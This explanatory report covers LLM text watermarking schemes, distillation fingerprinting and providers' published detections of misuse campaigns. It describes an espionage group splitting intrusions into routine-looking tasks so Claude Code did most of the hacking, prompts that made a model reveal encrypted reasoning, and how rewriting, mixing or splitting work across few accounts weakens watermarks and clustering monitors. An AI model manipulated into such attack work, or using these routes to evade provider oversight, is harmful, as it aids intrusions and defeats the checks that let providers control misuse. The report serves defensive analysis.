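The monitors described so far examine what customers send. After an answer leaves the server, the provider can recognise it only from the text itself. To make their text recognisable, some providers add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that anyone with the secret key can test for. The watermark uses no hidden characters, so it survives copying and pasting.

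### How a key leaves a pattern

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that is easiest to follow. Before the model chooses a token, the server combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The division looks random and changes from one position to the next, but the same key and preceding token always produce the same division. The server then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token and samples as usual.

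The bonus works like the logit bias described earlier. If the green tokens together have half the probability, a bonus of 1.1 triples their odds, so a green token comes up 75 percent of the time.

To test a text, a detector repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens. It needs the key but not the model. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and *G* of the text's *T* tokens are green, the detector computes

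z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

This z-score is how many standard deviations the green-token count is above the count expected by chance. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 400 tokens has about 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. A marked text in which 75 percent of the tokens are green has 300, so z is 10. A detector that requires a z of at least 4 would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 30,000.

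The bonus has much less effect where the model has little choice. Suppose the model gives one token a 99 percent chance at every position. If that token is red, the bonus raises the chance of a green token from 1 percent to about 3 percent. If it is green, the bonus raises the chance from 99 to 99.7 percent. On average, 51.3 percent of the tokens are green, and a detector would need about 24,000 tokens to reach a z-score of 4.

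Favouring green tokens also changes what the model writes. Another family of designs avoids this by replacing the random numbers used in sampling with numbers computed from the key, so each token keeps its original probability on average. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

Aaronson's version, Gumbel-max, gives each token *v* a keyed number *R_v* between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest value of R_v^(1/p_v), where *p_v* is the model's probability for it. Suppose "big" has a probability of 0.6 and a keyed number of 0.5, while "large" has 0.4 and 0.7. The values are 0.32 for "big" and 0.41 for "large", so the server writes "large". The keyed numbers change with the preceding words, and over many positions with these probabilities, "big" would still be picked 60 percent of the time.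 But the picked tokens tend to have high keyed numbers, and the detector checks for this pattern.

With a single key, Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so a customer who asked for 128 samples would get 128 identical ones. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a method from Meta, restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token by tournament instead. In the simplest form, the server draws two candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, then uses the key and the preceding tokens to score each candidate 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the server breaks ties at random. If the candidates are different tokens, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, because both score 0 only a quarter of the time. If they are the same token, its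 score is 1 only half the time, so there is no pattern to detect. The real system runs several rounds with new scores in each, and the detector looks for an unusually large number of 1s.

Google DeepMind also tried the watermark on part of Gemini's live traffic. According to Anthropic, users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers showed no statistically significant difference.

### Which providers mark their text

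Text watermarks became common in 2026 because of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated content in a form that machines can detect. The requirement took effect on August 2. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026).

| Company | Watermark | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini app and website, Gemini API |
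| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Claude models in Anthropic's products, its API and three cloud platforms, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and the API if the customer switches it on |

Google DeepMind (2024) began by watermarking text from the Gemini app and website. A reply in the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* corrects an earlier answer and confirms that text from the API is watermarked too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists every supported model, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or related sampling settings. Newer models reject unusual values for those settings, so customers can't disturb the watermark that way.

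OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark on October 5, and API customers can choose whether to use it (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Composite systems mostly use the API, so much of the OpenAI text in them will be unmarked, and anyone who wants to hide the text's origin has no reason to turn the watermark on. Anthropic doesn't give its API customers this choice.

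Detection depends on the text's length and subject. In OpenAI's tests, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, but it did substantially worse on mathematics. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, reports 91 to 95 percent detection for 256-token answers at a stricter target of 0.1 percent. In Mistral's own comparison, its method outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal when all the methods were set to reduce the variety of the text by the same amount.

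### When only part of a text is marked

A composite system may mix the model's words with text from people or other models. If a share *f* of the tokens is marked, and green tokens make up a share *p* of the marked part and γ of the rest, the expected z-score is

z = f√T (p − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ))

If 160 of 400 tokens are marked (f = 0.4), with p = 0.75 and γ = 0.5 as before, about 120 of those 160 are green. About 120 of the other 240 are also green, so the total is 240 and z is 4. If only 80 tokens are marked (f = 0.2), the total is about 220 and z is 2. About one unmarked text in 44 scores at least that high, so a provider couldn't conclude much from that score.

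Because z grows with the square root of the length, the detector needs four times as much text when the marked share is halved. At f = 0.2, it would need 1,600 tokens to get back to a z of 4. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) prove that the evidence for OpenAI's watermark also grows with the length times the square of the marked share.

They also show that the amount of text needed for detection depends on how much the model's token choices vary. Suppose the model already picks its most likely token nearly every time, and its chance of picking any other token then halves. textGrain would need roughly four times as much text for detection, while Gumbel-max would need only about twice as much. textGrain leaves more of the choice to chance after the key is fixed, but the proof attributes its greater need for text to the particular way it does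 this. Another design could keep as much randomness and be easier to detect.

The mixing formula assumes that the fragments keep their pattern, which requires every marked token to still follow the same token or tokens that the server used to compute its score. In the green-list example, a fragment moved into another text loses the pattern only at its first token, which now has a new predecessor. If the server uses the last four tokens, the fragment loses the pattern at its first four. Losing four tokens hardly matters for a pasted page, but it would remove most of the evidence from fragments of five or six words. More generally, rewriting a text weakens its watermark.

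If the marked words are all in one place, a detector can get a stronger signal by testing that part alone. In the example with 80 marked tokens, z is 2 for the whole text but about 4.5 for the marked passage. Since the passage could be anywhere, the detector has to test many passages, which makes a high score by chance more likely, so it needs a higher threshold. Sander and colleagues report that searching this way still detects the watermark with high confidence when the surrounding text makes the document ten times as long, while tests of the whole document fail. Such a search would find a pasted paragraph but doesn't help much with single sentences scattered through a report.

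A watermark is hard to detect in the program assembled from three functions that list, compress and upload files, even if nobody changes a word. Each function is short, and the code leaves little choice about most of its tokens. Anthropic says that code generally has less watermarking than other text, although comments and other arbitrary choices of words can still carry it. A provider that found the finished program might have too little evidence to tell that its own model wrote the functions.

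### Text that comes back to the provider

A provider's servers can test text for a watermark only if the text comes back in a later request. Running the detector on every request would take little compute, since it needs only the key, but a positive result would usually come from ordinary use. Customers resend the whole conversation with each message, agents return code that the model wrote earlier, and people paste old answers into new chats to revise them.

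A provider that still has its logs could search them for the same passage. A match would be better evidence than a watermark, because the log also identifies the account that received the answer. The watermark is useful when the log no longer exists, for example because the customer has a zero-retention contract.

A watermark could also help a provider check a conversation's history. As explained earlier, Anthropic's check on earlier turns works only when the conversation contains a reasoning block. Without one, a developer can invent an answer and attribute it to the model. The visible text of a supported model's answer should have a watermark, so if a 400-token answer showed no trace of one, the provider would have some reason to think that its model hadn't written it. The evidence would be weak for code and short answers, and a genuine answer copied from a different conversation would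 pass this check.

Anthropic currently offers its detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar organisations, and to some businesses that have to check their own outputs. Anthropic doesn't mention using it to test incoming requests.

### Text published elsewhere

To test text outside its servers, a provider needs a copy. It can download an article or a public program, but a composite system's output may go into a private database or run on one person's computer.

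Each provider uses its own watermark key, so its detector treats another company's marked text like human writing. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) found that no available method can work across providers unless the providers and regulators agree on how to do it.

If someone could run both companies' detectors on the same text, the results could give direct evidence of recombination. Suppose half of a 400-token article comes from Claude and half from Gemini, with both watermarks as strong as in the earlier example. Each company's detector would give a z of 5, and the two positive results would show that both models had contributed. They wouldn't show whether someone had combined two separate answers or had Claude rewrite part of a Gemini draft.

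Anthropic designed its watermark to contain no information about the user, the organisation or the chat, so two answers from the same model carry the same watermark even if they went to unrelated accounts. The watermark therefore can't reveal that someone pooled answers from different accounts. It also can't reveal that a customer picked one answer from 50 samples, since all 50 carry it.

### Models trained on marked text

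A watermark can also pass into another model. A model learns which words tend to follow which in its training text, so if that text favours green tokens, the model will slightly favour them too, even without the key. Researchers call this effect radioactivity. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues showed that it can reveal whether a language model was trained on a watermarked model's output. With access to the suspect model's weights, they could detect the effect with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked.

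To test a suspect model, the provider does the same count as before on the model's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a version for models whose weights are secret. The provider prepares many text openings, has the suspect model choose the next token for each, and calculates the share of green tokens. A share well above γ would be evidence that the model's choices are not independent of the provider's key.

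The provider can detect even an extremely faint pattern because it can collect as many answers as it likes. If the suspect model chooses green tokens 52 percent of the time instead of 50, a 400-token answer gives a z of only 0.8, but 10,000 tokens give a z of 4. At 51 percent, the provider would need 40,000 tokens for the same z, which is fewer than many customers use in a day. The tokens need to come from varied contexts because repetitions of the same phrase aren't independent evidence.

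*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) concludes that a watermark intended only to identify distilled models can be much sparser than an ordinary text watermark, since the test combines many answers. An ordinary watermark has to be strong enough to detect in one short passage.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mark Your LLM*, measured how long an inherited watermark lasts. They were studying how to protect openly released models, but one of their methods closely resembles distillation through an API. They generated text with a watermarked model, trained an unmarked model on that text, and then trained the second model further, as someone adapting it might. The table shows their results for a green-list watermark in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Each figure is the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong if there were no watermark, so smaller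 numbers mean stronger evidence of a watermark.

| Further training | Many answers tested together | Single texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^−548 | 10^−11 |
| Instruction tuning (sample requests with good answers) | 3 × 10^−131 | 0.03 |
| Instruction tuning, then training on preferences between answers | 10^−71 | 0.08 |
| More general text, changing only a small set of added weights | 10^−12 | 0.5 |
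| More general text, changing all the weights | 1 | 0.5 |

Instruction tuning made the watermark hard to find in a single text but left overwhelming evidence across many answers. Extensive training on general text removed it completely. These conditions favour the provider, because the marked training text came from a watermarked version of the same model. A company that distils Claude or Gemini would normally train a different model and might mix the collected answers with a lot of other text.

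In TextSeal, Sander and colleagues extended the approach to reasoning traces and found that student models (those trained on another model's outputs) again inherited a detectable signal. Many other fingerprints use patterns in behaviour instead of tokens. *Asking Back* (2026) instructs the served model to end some of its answers with a follow-up question. A model trained on those answers picks up the habit, which the provider can look for using ordinary queries. Another language model judges whether the habit is present, and its judgements agreed well with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Models also ask follow-up questions without having been trained on another model's outputs, so the provider would have to compare the suspect model's rate with that of similar models.

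*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out requirements for a fingerprint in reasoning traces. For a small error rate ε, the provider's test should flag a student model trained on marked traces with probability at least 1 − ε, and one trained on clean traces with probability at most ε. The marking should also lower the accuracy of the student and the served model by no more than ε each. The limit on the student's loss of accuracy distinguishes fingerprinting from deliberately spoiling the answers sent to a suspected harvester.

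All of these marks have to be in place before the outputs are harvested, a limitation that *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes for watermark-based methods in general. This kind of test therefore can't detect answers collected from Claude before Anthropic introduced its watermark.

A positive test also doesn't show how the marked text got into the training data. Claude's watermark now goes into everything that supported models write, and people publish some of it. A company that trains a model on web pages will therefore collect some marked text without querying Claude. This probably leaves a much weaker trace than deliberate distillation, but the provider would need to know how strong a trace ordinary web text leaves before accusing anyone of distillation.

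### Identifying a model from unmarked text

Without a watermark, a tester can still check whether a particular model would have been likely to write a text. If the model gives low probabilities to many of the words, another source is more plausible. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, shows why this check is harder than it sounds.

The audit is for customers who suspect that a service is answering some of their requests with a cheaper model than the one they paid for. The customer needs the advertised model's weights to calculate how unlikely that model was to produce each answer. But an honest service may use an unfamiliar temperature, discourage repetition or add its own system prompt, and each makes the answers look less typical of the model.

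API-TAIL deals with this in three steps. For each answer, it adds up how surprising the tokens are under the advertised model, subtracts the total expected at a given temperature, and divides by the standard deviation. It then finds the temperature at which the batch's average score is closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the service's settings because they shift all the answers together. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with what the advertised model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

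TokenRhythm tested the audit on 26 honest services running two open models, with 200 requests per audit. The audit wrongly flagged each service at most 6.9 percent of the time. When another model had written 10 percent of the answers, the audit detected this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

In two of the cases, the substitute was the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, served by different companies. With each service's default settings, the audit detected the substitution 69 percent of the time for one company and never for the other. Even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers, the rates were 98 percent and 7 percent. When the testers fixed the sampling settings and limited answers to 30 tokens, the rates were much closer, at 33 percent and 42 percent when the substitute wrote 10 percent of the answers. The way a company runs a model can therefore affect identification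 as much as the choice of model.

A provider has its own model's weights, so it could run a similar test on text it suspects came from its servers. But the calculation also needs the prompt behind each answer, which a published text doesn't normally include, and a document assembled from several answers has no single prompt. Commercial detectors of AI writing look for patterns of phrasing. These patterns are less useful for proving which model wrote a text, because many are common to several models and a model distilled from another may pick up its phrasing.

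### What a positive test proves

A strong positive result is good evidence that the provider's model produced or processed some of the words, but it can't establish how large a part the model played. In the mixing formula, a z of 4 could come from a text in which 40 percent of the tokens have a strong mark, or from one written entirely by the model with so little choice of words that only 60 percent of the tokens are green. Anthropic also warns that the test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

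A watermark doesn't show who is responsible for the final text either. The European Commission study points out that if a watermark survives editing, someone can change a harmless answer into a malicious one that still carries the provider's mark. Digitally signed metadata, such as the content credentials that Anthropic attaches to some files, is much harder to forge but easy to remove.

The person who combined the text may also never have used the model. Someone could copy two watermarked paragraphs from different websites into a report, and the provider's detector would correctly identify both. The provider would still not know who requested the paragraphs, who combined them, or whether the report served a purpose the provider forbids.

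## What have providers detected in practice, and which signals gave it away?

Since late 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each described campaigns they caught on their own servers. The first involved a split task, and most of the others were distillation attempts. Typically, the provider noticed a pattern in the requests, then used account, payment and network records to identify who was responsible.

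### A hacking campaign in small pieces

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Its operators split each intrusion into small technical tasks, presented them to Claude as routine work, and said they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

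Security testers ask for many of the same tasks every day, so a single task revealed little. Anthropic says it detected the activity in mid-September because it was sustained, but by then the operators had avoided notice long enough to launch the campaign. Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them and notified affected organisations.

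Anthropic didn't say when the campaign had begun, so nobody outside the company can work out how long detection took. It also published no network addresses or samples of the attackers' tools. Security researchers criticised this because they couldn't check the attribution.

### How investigators look across conversations

Finding such a campaign requires looking for patterns across many conversations, most of which belong to innocent customers who expect privacy. Anthropic's published method for this is Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024.

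A language model first writes a short summary of each conversation, such as "writing product descriptions", with instructions to leave out names and other personal details. An encoder turns the summaries into embeddings, and an algorithm called k-means sorts them into a chosen number of clusters. It looks for the cluster centres μ that minimise

Σ_i ‖z_i − μ_c(i)‖²

where z_i is the embedding of summary *i* and μ_c(i) is the centre of its cluster. A model then gives each cluster a title and a description, and Clio discards clusters with too few users or conversations. Analysts see the titles and sizes, not the conversations. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94 percent accuracy.

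In September 2024, this method exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the network because the coordinated pattern broke its rules, even though no single conversation did.

Clio is better suited to detecting spam networks than a task split among a few accounts. If it showed only clusters with at least 50 users (an invented number), a task split among five accounts would not appear in the results, even if all the pieces were in one cluster. The pieces would probably be in different clusters anyway, because Clio sorts by topic. It would group a request to compress files with other programmers' requests to compress files.

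Investigators can also follow the model's output to other websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how the company connected two groups of accounts through the social network X. A ChatGPT account in one group had generated a post about alleged hacking of mobile networks by US intelligence agencies, and X accounts from the other group reposted it. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI concluded that they were probably part of one operation. This worked because the operation published its results, which someone assembling a private program doesn't need to do.

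### Google's report of early 2026

Google was the first of the three to describe a large distillation campaign in 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that the campaign involved more than 100,000 requests to Gemini.

According to the February report by Google's threat intelligence group, the requests tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the language of the question. They covered many kinds of tasks in languages other than English, which suggested to Google that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in those languages. The signal was therefore the text of the requests. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, but it didn't name who was responsible.

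In a memo to the US Congress at about the same time, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder. Just Security reports that OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to access those models.

### Three companies and 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's report of February 23, 2026, describes its evidence in more detail. It covers three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which together used the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier. The table is based on Anthropic's descriptions of the three campaigns.

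| Company | Exchanges | Signs in the traffic | Evidence that identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised timing, identical patterns and shared payment methods across accounts | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types, which made coordination harder to see | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
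| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Heavy use for coding and tools, with a sudden switch to a newly released model | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The pattern of requests showed that someone was probably collecting training data. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest analyst could write such a prompt, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

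Some of DeepSeek's requests were more revealing. Its accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data for a reasoning model. They also asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and a company can use such grades in reinforcement learning to decide which of its own model's answers to reward. Other requests were for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Those are some evidence of where the customer operates, but many companies in China could use the answers.

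Anthropic relied mainly on account and infrastructure evidence to name a company. It lists network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata helped identify the company in all three cases, but Anthropic doesn't explain what it contained, so outsiders can't judge how easily someone could have faked it or whether the employees were acting for their employer.

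The case against MiniMax is probably the easiest to believe, because its behaviour also fits that of a company harvesting answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company whose product depended on Claude would normally test a new model before switching, whereas someone harvesting answers has a reason to switch immediately. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training, but doesn't say how long any of the three campaigns ran before it noticed them.

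Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which sent an average of more than 3,400 requests each. That is more than two of the 1,500-query windows in the tests by Liu and colleagues, so a provider could have run a detector on many of these accounts separately.

The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so investigators who found the network would still have had to separate the two. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

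### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

In June 2026, Anthropic made a larger accusation, this time against the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind against it (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). The campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (The News International, 2026). Anthropic told US lawmakers that the exchanges came through 25,000 fake accounts (Ingham, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI*, 2026).

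By September the figure had grown to 151 million, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes press coverage of Anthropic's next threat report. The later figure may cover a longer period, or Anthropic may have connected more accounts to the campaign after June. In the second case, Anthropic initially missed four-fifths of a campaign it already knew about.

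Anthropic's threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its distillation cases involve seven Chinese companies, including Xiaomi and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). According to ClawBeat, the operators used fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. The owner of a stolen card or key may complain, which can give the provider a lead that doesn't depend on the prompts.

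Some of the other methods give a provider far less to detect. ClawBeat reports that companies silently passed their own customers' requests on to Claude and bought transcripts of conversations from resellers. Customers' requests lack the narrow focus that gave away the February campaigns. A company that trains its model on bought transcripts, a method Okta had warned about, may never send Anthropic a request.

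In a joint advisory that month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made their own accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and said Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models were affected.

The agencies recommend that providers monitor the ratio of a subscription's usage to its price, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and accounts with the throughput of a large business. The first signal would reveal a flat-rate subscription shared by a team of developers, which the agencies describe as one way the companies saved money. All three can occur innocently, for example when a new customer starts a large batch job on the first day. The agencies also report that the companies spread their requests over several providers and switched automatically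 to another route when a provider blocked them.

According to the agencies, MiniMax tried to make Claude Code identify as a MiniMax product. Such an instruction has to appear in the text the customer sends, so a provider could search for it. But honest businesses also give the model their own product's name, so the provider would need other evidence too.

At least one part of the advisory is unreliable, because its dates for DeepSeek can't be right. The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had already come out in January 2025, though DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3 and may have used some of this data for the updates. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and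 run. Moonshot could have trained on that model's answers without sending OpenAI any requests.

### Four prompts per user

The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on September 30 looked very different from Anthropic's cases. Johnson (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Low-level activity began on July 1 and grew gradually. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the same extraction pattern. By July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI reported that it had fully disrupted the operation.

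The 4,000 users sent an average of only four matching prompts each over those two days, too few for any test of a single account's query distribution to work. OpenAI could find the campaign because the prompts had something unusual in common. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to reproduce it as readable text in another. Few customers have an honest reason to do this, so even one such prompt is suspicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators didn't break the encryption or gain access to stored conversations.

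Disruption came 27 days after the earliest known activity and three or four days after the surge. It's unclear from OpenAI's phrase "earliest observed activity" whether the company recognised the activity as an attack on July 1 or found those first prompts later by searching its logs for the pattern.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but it isn't sure that all the activity was related. Johnson notes that it gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI's account is weaker than Anthropic's from February, which at least listed the kinds of evidence behind each attribution.

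After the campaign, OpenAI fixed the bug that had let users move reasoning between conversations, tightened its controls on new accounts and expanded its network monitoring. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability in August, and OpenAI believes other companies' models have it too.

### What the defences achieved

On October 12, Anthropic published the results of its new defences, which include the check on earlier turns described above. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" fell by 90 to 99 percent. This figure covers only the model's reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers in large numbers.

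Anthropic calls this early evidence, but the company can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers switched to a method that its classifiers miss, the count would fall even though the extraction continued.

许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes the classifiers as a two-stage system that blocks attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning, including requests to restate earlier reasoning in another form. Their false positive rate is below 0.1 percent, which means they rarely block innocent customers. 许 doesn't report their recall, so we can't tell from this article how much extraction they miss.

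Anthropic also tested how much a model's reasoning helps a distiller. It trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The first student solved 402 problems (80.4 percent) and the second solved 359 (71.8 percent). Full reasoning helped considerably, but the student trained on summaries still solved most of the problems. The published results don't include the students' scores before this training, so we can't tell how much of the 71.8 percent came from Claude.

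Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Zhipu, for example, of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3.

OpenAI followed with its own results on November 20. *Combatting adversarial distillation* separates protecting individual requests from investigating coordinated campaigns. For individual requests, O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now also drops reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message, much as Anthropic does.

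A lower success rate makes the remaining campaigns easier to detect. If every attempt had the same chance of success, collecting 10,000 reasoning traces would take about 18,500 attempts at 54 percent and 5 million at 0.2 percent. But an attacker who found a working method would keep using it, so the real difference could be much smaller. The 0.2 percent figure comes from an internal test in which six AI models played the attackers, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

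新智元 also reports that OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts in a week, often a whole network at a time. Banning whole networks makes sense when operators can replace single accounts within hours. The number of bans also depends on how many fraudulent accounts there are, so a large number doesn't prove that detection is good.

### The dispute over the accusations

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US agencies' allegations on September 9. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry argued that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique.

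The accused companies have made fewer public replies. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported on the June letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese competitors.

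Nobody disputes that distillation is common. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cost-effective way to transfer skills between models and distinguishes authorised from adversarial uses. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The ministry's point that the technique is neutral therefore doesn't answer the specific charge that companies used false accounts and broke the providers' terms. Its objection that facts are missing is stronger, because the providers have published very little that an outsider could check.

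The accusers also have something to gain. Moonshot's Kimi models compete with theirs at a much lower price. Anthropic used its February account to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, and OpenAI has called on Congress for legislation and tighter export controls, according to 新智元. The Decoder sees some irony in the companies' complaints about data theft, since they trained their own models on large amounts of other people's writing.

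But distillers also pay for what they use, which gives providers a reason not to block them. Anthropic reports that it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic. At the current prices of Claude Fable 5.2, a trillion tokens would cost between $8 million and $40 million before discounts, depending on the mix of input and output. This incentive makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the campaigns, though it could still have exaggerated their importance.

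How much distillation contributed to the Chinese models is a separate question, which *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask before they adopt new restrictions. The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. That inference is weak because the scale shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much worse their models would have been without it.

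DeepSeek's own research shows that training on a larger model's answers can improve a small model considerably. For its 2025 paper on R1, the company trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated with R1. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while the same starting model solved 47.0 percent after large-scale reinforcement learning instead. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth as many, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows what they added to a much larger model.

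### The campaigns nobody caught

These cases are a poor guide to how often providers succeed, because they include only campaigns that someone detected. Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) described the leading companies' efforts to monitor and prevent misuse as having "mixed success".

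Providers probably catch large campaigns more easily than small ones. The distillation cases above range from tens of thousands of prompts to 151 million exchanges, and someone who collects 5,000 answers on one subject would be much harder to notice. None of these campaigns came to light because a customer chose among samples or biased tokens. Few people may misuse models in those ways, or providers may not look for it.

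Two providers could estimate what they have missed by comparing their lists. If one finds *n*₁ campaigns, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With 12 campaigns on one list, 10 on the other and 6 on both, the estimated total is 20. The lists contain 16 different campaigns, so both providers would have missed about four. Biologists use this method to count animals, and it assumes that being on one list doesn't make a campaign more likely to be on the other. Providers exchange leads, and a campaign hard for one to detect is probably hard for the other, so the true number missed would probably be higher than four.

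## How often would an alarm be right, and what does a wrong one cost?

More sensitive detectors can catch smaller campaigns, but they will also flag more innocent customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what share of the alarms are right. That share depends on the detectors' recall, their false positive rate and the base rate, which is how common the targeted activity is across all traffic.

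### Rare targets and false alarms

People often forget the base rate when they judge an alarm. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

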